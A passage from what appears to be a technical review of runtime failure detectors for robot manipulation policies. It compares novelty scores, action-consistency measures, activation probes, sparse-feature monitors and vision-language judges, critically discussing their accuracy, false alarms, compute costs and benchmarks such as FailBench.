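Xu and colleagues found the same problem on their real robot. They changed the folding task by starting with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula next to it, and the cleaning task by using a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds from the original conditions, some scores flagged every rollout, although the policies still completed 58% of the folding runs and 40% of the cleaning runs. Xu and colleagues observed that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggested that they should perhaps count as failures. That would improve the measured accuracy only by changing the definition of failure. Another option is to reset the threshold using new successes, but the robot would have to work without a suitable monitor while collecting them.

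A novelty score can also stay low when something important changes. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A neat grasp of the wrong mug could then get a low score even if the camera clearly showed the mistake.

### Narrower inputs

If a new tablecloth causes false alarms, the designer can remove the tablecloth from the monitor's input. RAFAIL, by Schneider and colleagues, does this by scoring pairs of task-relevant objects. An object graph is similar, with a node for each object and edges for relations such as "in the gripper" or "on the shelf". The graph omits the tablecloth's colour, but it also omits anything else the designer left out, and it will be wrong if the object tracker confuses two mugs.

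A robot-conditioned normalizing flow estimates how probable the objects' movements are given the robot's state, p(objects | robot). A mug that stays on the table is normal while the gripper is elsewhere, but improbable once the gripper has closed around it and moved up. The score can therefore detect a missed grasp that a monitor of the arm's path alone would overlook.

Changes in the scene's appearance don't affect force and torque readings. These sensors suit industrial tasks with a repeated motion, such as the electronics assembly that Rodriguez and colleagues monitored. But other harmless changes can cause false alarms. For example, a mug that is 100 grams heavier adds about one newton to the load, so a monitor fitted to runs with a lighter mug may flag a good grasp.

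### Disagreement in the actions

Variation in the action chunks that the policy samples can also indicate that something is wrong. At each prediction, the policy samples a batch of 32 to 256 chunks, and the robot executes one of them. Agia's signal, statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), compares the overlapping parts of the new batch and the previous one.

Let P be the distribution of the overlapping actions in the previous batch and Q the distribution in the new one. One measure of the distance between them is the maximum mean discrepancy:

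D(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

The sequences a and a′ come from P, and b and b′ come from Q. The similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), where c is a positive constant, is 1 for identical sequences and close to 0 for very different ones. If P and Q are the same, D is 0. The failure score is the sum of the distances since the start of the rollout.

Agia and colleagues reason that a chunk of future actions depends on how the policy predicts the scene will develop. If the mug moves with the gripper as predicted, the next batch should resemble the last one. If the mug slips, the policy must predict from a situation its earlier chunks did not account for, and the two batches may differ sharply.

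Römer and colleagues measure the spread within a single batch instead. They convert the sampled actions to gripper positions, divide the space into cells and compute the share p of samples in each cell. With i running over the H future steps in the chunk and c over the cells, the action-chunk entropy is

s = −Σ_i Σ_c p_{i,c} log₂ p_{i,c}

The entropy is low if the samples form a few tight clusters, even when the clusters are far apart. Variance is less informative, because if half the samples pass to the left of a kettle and half to the right, the variance is high even though both routes are fine. In the Close Box tests, a monitor based on output variance caught only 26% of failures.

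A simplified example with one future step shows how the two action scores differ. Suppose that k is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 otherwise.

| Previous batch | New batch | STAC distance | Entropy of the new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 | 1 bit |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| All left | All right | 2 | 0 bits |
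| Evenly spread over eight directions | Evenly spread over eight directions | 0 | 3 bits |
| All towards the wrong mug | All towards the wrong mug | 0 | 0 bits |

In the second row, the STAC distance rises even though the policy has only settled on one of two good routes. Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's poor results on three simulated tasks with several valid solutions to this effect; it caught fewer than half of the failures there. Entropy misses the abrupt change of direction in the third row. Only entropy detects a policy that keeps spreading its samples widely, as in the fourth row, and neither score detects one that heads steadily for the wrong mug.

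Both scores also exclude the gripper's open and close commands. Agia and colleagues leave them out because they are binary, and Römer and colleagues use only the gripper's position. A premature command to let go therefore has no direct effect on either score.

### Does STAC detect trouble or just long runs?

Action disagreement worked much better than novelty on the resized boxes. STAC flagged 99% of the failures and 7% of the successes, with the first alarm after 14.7 seconds on average. Other scores based on the policy's output also did well. One, which adds noise to the sampled actions and measures how accurately the diffusion policy predicts that noise, flagged all the failures and 6% of the successes.

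The results on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target outline, are less clear. Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of over 90% for STAC. Römer and colleagues got 71% on test rollouts from the same dataset, with a TPR of 49% and an FPR of 7%. Their version of the score summed only the last 15 distances instead of all of them, and they averaged the results over a range of thresholds.

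Römer and colleagues conclude that the full sum detects failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failing one often continues until time runs out. Suppose every prediction adds exactly 1 to the score, all successes end within 30 predictions, and all failures continue to 38. A threshold of 30 then separates them perfectly, although the score measures only duration and the alarm comes after a successful run would have finished.

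STAC's detection times in FAIL-Detect fit this explanation. On the nut task, its average detection time was 352 steps, while successful runs averaged 151. When Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold with one that varied over the rollout, the average detection time fell to 119 steps. The constant threshold had therefore missed earlier evidence in the signal. Agia and colleagues show that the score rises faster in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so duration can't be the whole explanation.

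### A policy that is consistently wrong

A stalled policy may output nearly the same chunk again and again, and a policy with a wrong plan can carry it out smoothly. Agia and colleagues tested STAC on changed conditions that mostly produced such failures, and its TPR dropped to 44%. In one task, Cover Object, two robots have to spread a cloth over a box. The policy typically failed by releasing the cloth before reaching the box. The missing gripper command may have contributed to the low TPR, since the error is that the gripper opens too early.

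Sentinel combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks the robot's progress. The model receives about one image per second from the start of the rollout, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. Its instructions are to write questions about the movement of the robot and the objects, answer them from the images, assess whether the robot can still finish in time, and end with "ok" or "failure". The instructions also discourage answering "failure" unless the robot is unlikely to finish. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model reports a failure.

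The progress check needs video of the run. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single image in the Close Box tests, it classified every success as a failure. With video, it flagged 9% of successful runs and 77% of failed runs as failures, but its alarms came about 21 seconds into runs that could last 24.

| Test of Sentinel | TPR | FPR | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, original sizes | 100% | 14% | 5.5 s |
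| Close Box, changed sizes | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Push Chair, real robot | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

On the conditions that had reduced STAC's TPR to 44%, Sentinel reached 93%, and the FPR rose by 7%.

In the Push Chair task, a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. The test had ten successful runs and ten failures. The detector caught all ten failures, but the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate extends down to about 69%.

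Agia and colleagues also report that Sentinel detects over 97% of unknown failures across the simulated and real tasks. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, which occurred in about one in eight successful Close Box rollouts and one in ten successful chair rollouts. "Unknown" means that they used no failed rollouts to calibrate the monitor. They still gave the vision-language model some guidance about what could go wrong, because they told it in the task description that the chair should not rotate left or right, which was how the policy usually failed.

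### Requiring two signals at once

FIPER, a system by Römer and colleagues, combines signals in the opposite way, raising an alarm only when RND and action-chunk entropy both exceed their thresholds. It sums each score over a recent window so that one strange image or uncertain prediction has less influence. RND alone would flag a resized box as novel even if the policy can handle it, and entropy alone could flag a moment when several actions are reasonable. FIPER raises no alarm in either case unless the two coincide.

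The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, with changes to the objects or their starting positions. Detection times are given as a share of the maximum rollout length and cover only the failures that FIPER caught.

| Task | Test rollouts | TPR | FPR | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
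| PushT | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel, real | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Push Chair, real | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Average | | 92% | 35% | 30% |

The high average TPR comes with many false alarms. A monitor that flags 35% of all rollouts at random would also catch 35% of failures. For a fairer comparison, a stricter threshold gives FIPER the same 16% FPR as logpZO. At that rate, FIPER caught 72% of failures and logpZO caught 55%, but FIPER's average alarm came later, at 47% of the maximum length instead of 35%. For each method, Römer and colleagues picked the window length and threshold type that worked best across the test tasks, so results on new tasks could be worse.

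One change in the pretzel task is to rotate the rope around its own axis, which affects how it bends. The effect becomes visible only after the robot has put one end down and the rope starts to spring back, so a check for unfamiliar input before the robot moves would miss it. A monitor that keeps scoring new images might catch it.

Römer and colleagues also tested a version of FIPER that raised an alarm when either score crossed its threshold. With the threshold rules unchanged, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. Sentinel can use an either-or rule because both of its parts have low false-positive rates. For Close Box as a whole, STAC flagged 6% of successes and the vision-language model 9%, so together they could flag at most 15%, and they actually flagged 13%.

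Sentinel's rule works if each failure triggers at least one signal, while FIPER's works only if each failure triggers both. A policy that confidently follows a wrong plan in an unfamiliar scene would have a high novelty score but low entropy, so FIPER would not raise an alarm. The smooth failures in Cover Object suggest that such cases occur, but FIPER's tests did not include that task. If the scene is also familiar, as when the robot takes the wrong mug from the usual table, there is no reason for either of FIPER's scores to rise. Sentinel's progress check could catch the mistake if the task description specifies the right mug and the camera shows which one the robot has taken.

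### What the extra signals cost

Scores that need many action samples can slow the robot down. Xu and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per step for logpZO on the nut task and 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled chunks, using the same type of graphics processor. A robot that executes eight actions at ten per second before it predicts again has 0.8 seconds for the computation, which is too short for STAC at that speed. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their real-robot tests for this reason.

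Agia and colleagues, however, call STAC's computational overhead negligible. They sampled the chunks in parallel and used batches of only 32 in two of their four tasks, so the overhead depends heavily on the policy and the batch size. FIPER also needs a batch of chunks for its entropy score and requires training an RND network for each policy. Römer and colleagues found the computation manageable on a desktop graphics card but warn that it could be difficult on a mobile robot.

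Sentinel's vision-language model was much slower. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, and Sentinel queried it twice per rollout. A query sent 12 seconds into a Close Box run would return at 26 seconds, two seconds after the time limit. Agia and colleagues accept such delays because they expect a lack of progress to be less urgent than erratic movement. That is reasonable for a stalled arm, but there is much less time to respond when a policy steadily carries a full mug past the edge of the shelf.

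## Failure predictors trained on the policy's internal states

A monitor fitted only to successful runs has no information about what failure looks like, but a monitor can also be trained on labelled failures if they are available. Several recent monitors trained this way use a probe, a small network that reads the policy's hidden activations and outputs a failure score at every step. The activations are the lists of numbers that one layer of the policy's network passes to the next. Training the probe does not change the policy, so the robot behaves exactly as it did before.

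Probes add little runtime because the policy computes its activations anyway. *SAFE* reports an overhead of less than a millisecond per prediction. Scores based on disagreement require multiple sampled action chunks, and sampling ten instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and the related π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

### Do failures on different tasks look alike inside the policy?

A VLA uses the same network for every instruction. If dropping a mug and dropping a pot produce similar internal states in that network, a probe trained on dropped mugs should also detect a dropped pot, and nobody would need to collect failures for each new task.

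*SAFE* used t-SNE to plot the policy's activations as points on a plane, a method designed to keep similar activations close together. When π0-FAST failed on LIBERO-10, its activations gathered in the same region of the plot, whatever the task. The paper calls this region the "failure zone", and in one rollout the activations entered it when the robot dropped a pot. t-SNE wasn't given the outcomes, so training on them can't explain the grouping.

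In the paper's other plots, OpenVLA's failing activations formed many small clusters instead of one zone, and it usually failed by freezing or shaking in place. On a real robot arm with 13 more varied tasks, the plot did not clearly separate failures from successes. π0-FAST mostly failed on LIBERO-10 by producing unstable actions that moved the arm into odd poses and out of the camera's view. Its activations may have been similar because the arm ended up in similar places, not because the network represents failure in general.

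### How SAFE scores a rollout

The SAFE probe reads activations from the policy's last layer, before the policy converts them into action tokens or, in π0, into the velocity field that produces the action. A single prediction yields many activation vectors, such as one per token, and SAFE combines them into one vector e_t, for example by averaging.

One version of the probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network g that looks at each step separately. A sigmoid function σ squeezes its output into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running sum:

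s_t = Σ_{τ=1}^{t} σ(g(e_τ))

The training data consist of rollouts labelled y = 1 for failure and y = 0 for success. For each rollout, the loss is

L = y Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y) Σ_t s_t

The loss is lowest when the score rises by 1 at every step of a failed rollout, so that s_t = t, and stays at 0 throughout a successful one.

The other version is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and its loss is the standard cross-entropy:

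L = −Σ_t [y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t)]

Both versions have only one or two layers and train in under a minute.

### Seen and unseen tasks

The researchers tested the probe on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST with 500 LIBERO-10 rollouts each, and on a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that copies scenes from real robot datasets. To test the probe on unseen tasks, they left three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks out of training, along with one of the four tasks for each of the two robots in SimplerEnv. Failed rollouts in LIBERO-10 always last longer than successful ones, so the researchers compared scores at the length of each task's shortest rollout.

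The table gives the AUROC on seen and then unseen tasks. The last column shows whichever baseline did best on the unseen tasks.

| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.72 | Cosine distance, 0.67 / 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 | STAC, 0.83 / 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.71 | Gripper variance, 0.77 / 0.75 |
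| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.80 | logpZO, 0.89 / 0.75 |
| Average | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.77 | Cosine distance, 0.81 / 0.74 |

SAFE had the best average on unseen tasks, but other scores beat it on two of the four tests. The cosine-distance baseline uses the same activations and labels as SAFE. It stores the activations from the training rollouts and checks whether a new activation is closer to the failures or to the successes. Its average of 0.74 suggests that most of SAFE's accuracy comes from the activations and labels, and that the trained network adds about four points.

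"Unseen" means that the probe had not been trained on the task. The LIBERO policies were checkpoints that their developers had fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the policies had probably been trained on the unseen tasks. That makes the test easier than one on tasks that are new to both the probe and the policy.

The detectors were less accurate on unseen tasks in the real-robot test than in simulation. The test used π0-FAST on a Franka arm, without fine-tuning it on the 13 tasks, and included 30 successes and 30 failures per task. SAFE-MLP had the highest AUROC on the three unseen tasks, but no method exceeded 0.64. The test also differed from the simulated ones in its cameras and variety of tasks, so it doesn't show which difference lowered the accuracy.

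### One label for hundreds of steps

Suppose a rollout lasts 300 steps and the mug slips at step 240. SAFE applies the rollout's "failed" label to every step, so the probe trains on the 239 normal steps before the slip as examples of failure, while almost identical steps from successful rollouts are labeled as success.

If the probe can't distinguish steps in failed rollouts from steps in successful ones, it minimizes cross-entropy by outputting the fraction of those steps that come from failed rollouts. On a task that fails 90% of the time, an ordinary first reach towards a mug would score 0.9. *SAFE* gives more weight to the rarer outcome, which corrects for an overall imbalance between successes and failures but not for differences between tasks.

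The MLP's loss makes the problem worse. For a failed rollout of T steps, it can be rearranged as

Σ_t (t − s_t) = Σ_τ (T − τ + 1)(1 − σ(g(e_τ)))

With T = 300, the first step has a weight of 300 and the last a weight of 1. The earliest steps therefore influence training the most, although they are the least likely to contain evidence of the failure.

A person could instead mark when each failure begins, but that takes frame-by-frame inspection, and different rules for defining the start can give times seconds apart.

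### Finding the failing steps from rollout labels

The Hide-and-Seek detector needs only one label per rollout. Its training assumes that a failed rollout contains at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful rollout. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout, the between-rollout loss compares the two highest scores:

L_inter = max(0, m − max_t s_t(failed) + max_t s_t(successful))

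With the margin m set to 1, a failed rollout whose score peaks at 0.8 and a successful one whose score peaks at 0.5 give a loss of 0.7. Training raises the failed rollout's peak and lowers the successful one's. The normal early steps of the failed rollout can keep low scores because the loss does not require high scores at every step.

A within-rollout loss then shapes the rest of the curve. It uses the sharpest rise in the score as the estimated start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. This works only once the score contains some information about failure, so the researchers train with the between-rollout loss alone for the first 50 passes through the data. On OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 82.5% with the between-rollout loss alone, 57.9% with the within-rollout loss alone and 84.3% with both.

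*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compares the detector with SAFE on two simulated benchmarks and a real xArm 6 robot. The table gives balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then unseen tasks, averaged over three alarm thresholds.

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 85.2% / 83.4% | 82.3% / 77.5% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 88.5% / 89.2% | 87.0% / 80.1% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 85.6% / 71.3% | 78.8% / 64.1% |
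| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 96.6% / 91.4% | 99.2% / 79.7% |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 96.8% / 97.2% | 78.4% / 87.8% |

Hide-and-Seek's advantage is larger on unseen tasks in four of the five tests. On the unseen VLABench tasks, though, it beat a simpler cosine-distance score, which reached 70.4%, by less than one point.

The researchers also trained a version of their detector with the failure label on every step. Its balanced accuracy was 19 points lower on both OpenVLA and π0. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm of labeling every step, because SAFE-MLP does the same and, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, was only about four points behind Hide-and-Seek on OpenVLA and five on π0.

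In OpenVLA's failed rollouts, the estimated failure onset came 41.7% of the way through on average, compared with 40.1% for the onsets GPT-5.2 marked from video. Training with GPT-5.2's onsets instead of the estimated ones barely changed accuracy, so the estimates are good enough for training. They may still be wrong for individual rollouts, because early and late errors can cancel in an average.

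### Adding a few time-stamped labels

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) use some hand-marked times in *FailureSpot* but try to minimize their number. An annotator marks the step at which the robot first clearly deviates from the task and, if it recovers, the step at which it gets back on course. A successful rollout can therefore contain failing steps.

The probe first trains on rough labels that a program computes from the policy's actions. For each step, the program adds up the disagreement between successive action chunks, the size of the planned actions, the size of the executed actions, and moving averages of all three. It then rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

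The partly trained probe outputs a failure probability p for every step, and its uncertainty at that step is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at p = 0.5. The annotator marks only the rollouts with the highest average uncertainty, and the probe trains further on those labels. Ma and colleagues trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and held out the other seven. They describe their 15% labelling budget in two ways, one implying about 14 marked rollouts and the other about 23.

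Ma and colleagues measured how well the score separates failing steps from normal ones. On the unseen tasks, FailureSpot's better version had an AUROC of 0.905 for π0, against 0.766 for SAFE-MLP. For π0-FAST, it reached 0.858, slightly above STAC's 0.839. For OpenVLA, SAFE-LSTM was slightly better, at 0.677 against FailureSpot's 0.665. FailureSpot was also poor at separating whole failed OpenVLA rollouts from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.503 for its MLP version and 0.561 for its LSTM. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so its successive predictions don't overlap and the rough labels contain less information. All of these tests were in simulation.

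An MLP probe trained only on the rough labels had an AUROC of 0.307 on π0's unseen tasks, so it usually ranked normal steps as more suspicious than failing ones. The labels were likely misleading because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which makes successive chunks agree. Adding hand-marked labels for randomly chosen rollouts raised the AUROC to 0.783, and labeling the most uncertain rollouts instead raised it to 0.905.

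### Features with names

A SAFE score of 0.9 gives an operator no indication of what is wrong. The activations themselves are hard to interpret because a network usually represents more things than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several meanings. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rebuilds a list of activations h from a large dictionary of directions u_i:

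ĥ = b + Σ_i α_i u_i

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i α_i. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most of the weights α_i at zero. For OpenVLA, the dictionary has 16,384 directions, called features, of which roughly 40 to 50 are active at a time.

The researchers name a feature after an item on a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next", only if that item is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The name must pass the same test on new rollouts. The monitor tracks whether each named feature is active, how much of the recent past it was active for, and how often it switched on and off. A logistic regression turns this record into a failure score. Ahmed and colleagues avoid most of the labelling problem by leaving out the steps of a failed rollout before an automatically computed onset.

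In simulation, the monitor restricted to named features was about as accurate as one that used all the activations. On π0.5, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full monitor. It detected 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, while the full monitor detected 95% with 6%. On two of three OpenVLA task sets, the two monitors had equal AUROCs, and on the third the restricted monitor scored slightly lower, at 0.89 compared with 0.91.

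What a human reader gains is a breakdown of the alarm. The score is linear in the recorded values z_j, so its difference from the average successful score s̄ splits exactly into separate contributions:

s_t − s̄ = Σ_j w_j (z_{t,j} − z̄_j)

In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the alarm sounded 32 steps after the onset, at step 66. The feature for closing the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had become active. An operator could infer that the policy had started to close the gripper without registering a grasp. A language model turns such records into short notes.

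These explanations are less reliable than the alarms. The failure type given in the notes was correct in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and about a third of π0.5 cases. Features also don't always affect the robot as their names suggest. When Ahmed and colleagues held single OpenVLA features at a high value, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. But on π0.5, raising the feature for +x movement reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

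### Sparse features on a physical robot

The evidence from real hardware is much weaker. Ahmed and colleagues ran π0.5 on a Franka arm in two tasks, placing a pot and its lid on a stove and stacking cups. The stove task had 11 failures and 8 successes, and the cup task had 14 and 8.

| Monitor | Stove AUROC (95% interval) | Cups AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) |
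| Named features | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) |
| Best variant with named features | 0.84 (0.64–1.00) | 0.70 (0.49–0.90) |

The intervals for both main monitors include 0.5, so their results are compatible with chance. Only the best stove variant clearly exceeds chance, and the researchers picked it from several after seeing the results. It caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. With so few successes, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from under 1% to about 53%.

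Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to how little of each failure was recorded. An operator stopped the robot about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the steps in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. When they cut the OpenVLA training data to the same number of rollouts as the robot had, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. This supports their explanation rather than a shortage of rollouts, but the differences in robot, camera and policy could also have contributed. All 14 cup failures came from a single arrangement of the objects, so even a better score on that task would be weak evidence of how the detector performs on other arrangements.

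The notes correctly described 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could check. The language model described only 1 or 2 of the 8 successful attempts with the cups as normal.

### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid failure labels altogether. They train a linear probe on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains. At step t of a run that lasts T steps, the target is 1 − t/T, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares the probe's estimate r_t with the amount that should remain if the run takes the average successful length μ:

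s_t = r_t − (1 − t/μ)

If successful runs average 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. An estimate that 0.8 of the task remains then gives a score of 0.3, which an operator can read as 30% of the task behind schedule. This is easier to interpret than an abstract failure score, but it doesn't identify the cause. It may also miss failures that cause no delay, such as delivering the wrong mug on time.

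The score also increases with time by construction. If a slow but successful run reaches step 300 with an estimated 10% of the task left, the expected remainder is −0.5, so the score is 0.6, twice the score in the earlier example. Like STAC's running sum, the score could therefore separate failures from successes by duration alone, and Bhardwaj and colleagues report no control for this.

The progress probe was tested in simulation on 600 π0.5 rollouts, half of them failures. It had an AUROC of 0.909 for whole rollouts, compared with 0.930 for SAFE-MLP, which was trained on 300 additional failed rollouts. At a fixed 5% false-positive rate, the probe caught 64% of failures by the end of the run, and SAFE-MLP caught 77%. On unseen tasks, their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.900 for the probe and 0.896 for SAFE-MLP.

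The real-robot test had 120 rollouts on a Franka arm, with ten successes and ten failures for each of six tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the progress probe separated failing from normal steps with an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.69 for logpZO. But averaging the six task results in their table equally gives 0.72 for the progress probe and 0.76 for logpZO, which reverses the ranking. The reported figures may pool the steps of all tasks.

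Results for individual tasks range from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The coffee score is far worse than chance because the probe usually gave failing steps lower scores than normal ones. The researchers suggest that spilled beans may barely change the policy's activations because they are small in the image. However, when they tested the probe on tasks left out of its training data, coffee pouring scored 0.84. The coffee result is hard to trust because it differs so much between two versions of the same probe and the task had only 20 rollouts.

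### A probe belongs to one policy

A probe learns what certain activations mean in one network. An update can change those activations even if the robot's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the next layer of the policy multiplies the activations e by a matrix W. If the update turns e into Re and W into WR⁻¹, where R is an invertible matrix, the next layer receives the same result as before:

WR⁻¹(Re) = We

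If a policy update changes the activations from e to Re but leaves the actions unchanged, a linear probe with weights w now computes w·Re instead of w·e. For example, with w = (2, −1) and e = (1, 0), the score is 2 before the update. If the update swaps the two activations, the score becomes −1. Real updates are more complicated than a swap, but nothing in ordinary policy training keeps the activations compatible with an old probe.

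The SimplerEnv tests in *SAFE* used a reproduction of π0 with two separately trained versions, one for each robot. Because the versions' activations differed, *SAFE* trained and tested a separate detector for each. It did not measure how well a detector trained on one version performs on the other.

An update can also change how the policy fails. On the same ten LIBERO tasks, Ma and colleagues found that π0 tended to repeat failed grasps, while π0-FAST tended to swing its arm too far and OpenVLA tended to stop moving. If a probe was trained on a policy that freezes, its training data may not include the failures that appear after developers fix the freezing.

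Training conditions also limit a probe, because its examples come from particular robots, cameras, objects and lighting. *SAFE* leaves open whether a probe would transfer to another robot or from simulation to the real world. Retraining takes little computing time but requires new labelled rollouts. For its real-robot test, *SAFE* used 780 rollouts from one policy, half of them failures.

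## Vision-language judges and predictive world models

A probe trained on a policy's activations may stop working when developers update the policy. A monitor that uses only the camera images, the instruction and the proposed actions doesn't depend on those activations. It can be a vision-language model (VLM) that judges the run, or a world model that predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts.

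### Asking a vision-language model

A developer can use a VLM as a judge by giving it camera frames and a prompt with the task instruction and a question such as "Has the robot failed?" If the task is to put a mug on a shelf, the mug's position after the run determines whether the robot succeeded. During the run, however, the mug may be unmoved only because the arm hasn't reached it yet, so Sentinel's progress check also gives the model the elapsed time and the time limit.

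The choice of frames determines which events the model can detect. If a monitor spreads 32 frames over a three-minute run, they are almost six seconds apart, and a mug can fall and roll out of view between two of them. Sending only the last few seconds narrows the gaps but leaves out earlier footage, which the model may need to detect a skipped step.

More frames also cost more and take longer to process. With three cameras, 32 time points amount to 96 images per query, and one query every ten seconds comes to 1,728 images over three minutes. Smaller specialised models are faster. Liu and colleagues adapted RoboMeter, which estimates task progress from robot video, and gave it eight frames at a time. Each query took 0.11 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. On LIBERO-10, its balanced accuracy was 73.9% for OpenVLA and 83.1% for π0. The visual detector in their own system, ReAP, was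 less than a percentage point more accurate on each and took 0.01 seconds.

The accuracy of a VLM's verdicts and its confidence in them need separate tests. A developer can measure confidence by asking the model to write a percentage next to its answer, or by reading the probability that the network assigns to the word "success". Suppose two judges give identical verdicts on 100 attempts, and 77 of the verdicts are right. If one judge attaches 77% confidence to every verdict and the other attaches 99%, they are equally accurate, but the second is overconfident by 22 percentage points.

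### FailBench

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests judges' verdicts but not their confidence. Its 2,197 recorded attempts come from fourteen public sources, twelve with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,021 succeeded and 1,176 failed, and three quarters of the failures were not staged. The researchers kept the sources' outcome labels, but inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

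Each detector received the instruction and the finished recording and classified the attempt as a success or failure. Models that don't accept video received 32 evenly spaced frames. A live monitor would have less evidence because the final frames wouldn't exist yet.

The thirteen detectors were six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for general robot work, and five trained specifically to detect robot failures. The table gives their balanced accuracy averaged over the thirteen sources that contain both outcomes, then for three of those sources.

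| Detector | Type | Average | Contact-rich assembly | Bin picking | Staged mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 77% | 60% | 89% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 75% | 58% | 67% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 69% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | General | 69% | 54% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 65% | 53% | 63% | 83% |
| Guardian | Failure | 63% | 53% | 50% | 70% |
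| RoboReward-8B | Failure | 62% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot | 61% | 49% | 58% | 58% |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure | 59% | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot | 54% | 50% | 43% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 53% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure | 51% | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure | 50% | 49% | 46% | 43% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best average, but it dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Its results ranged from 60% to 90% across sources, so the average is a poor guide to its accuracy on any particular robot. The bin-picking figures are less certain than the others because that source contributed only 13 successes, and misjudging one of them changes the balanced accuracy by almost four points.

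On this mix of sources, all five VLMs trained specifically to detect failures scored lower than the general models their developers had started from. Guardian came closest to its base model, at 62.7% against 62.9%, but two of the sources came from its own developers. On the other eleven, Guardian scored 59.6% and its base model 63.9%.

Testing on one source can hide a weakness, as it did with RoboFAC-7B. On the source with staged mistakes, which its developers had recorded, the model classified all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. The developers had reported 80.6% accuracy, but 79.7% of the attempts in their test set were failures, so a program that always output "failure" would have done almost as well.

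### Contact is harder to judge than coarse motion

In the assembly source, a person steers a robot arm to assemble and take apart small components on a standard task board. The thirteen detectors averaged 52% on this source, where chance is 50%. The best result, 60%, comes from 124 attempts and has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

If a robot moves the wrong block, a large part of the image changes and the final frame shows the mistake. But only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully inserted, and the gripper may cover them. In one failed attempt, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and output "success". It also judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

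Navasardyan and colleagues found these examples by informally inspecting a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma's. They could not count how often detectors missed each type of failure because the sources have no common list of types. The evidence that contact itself causes the difficulty therefore comes mainly from one source, which also differs from the others in its parts and task board. Contact is a plausible explanation, but FailBench does not isolate its effect.

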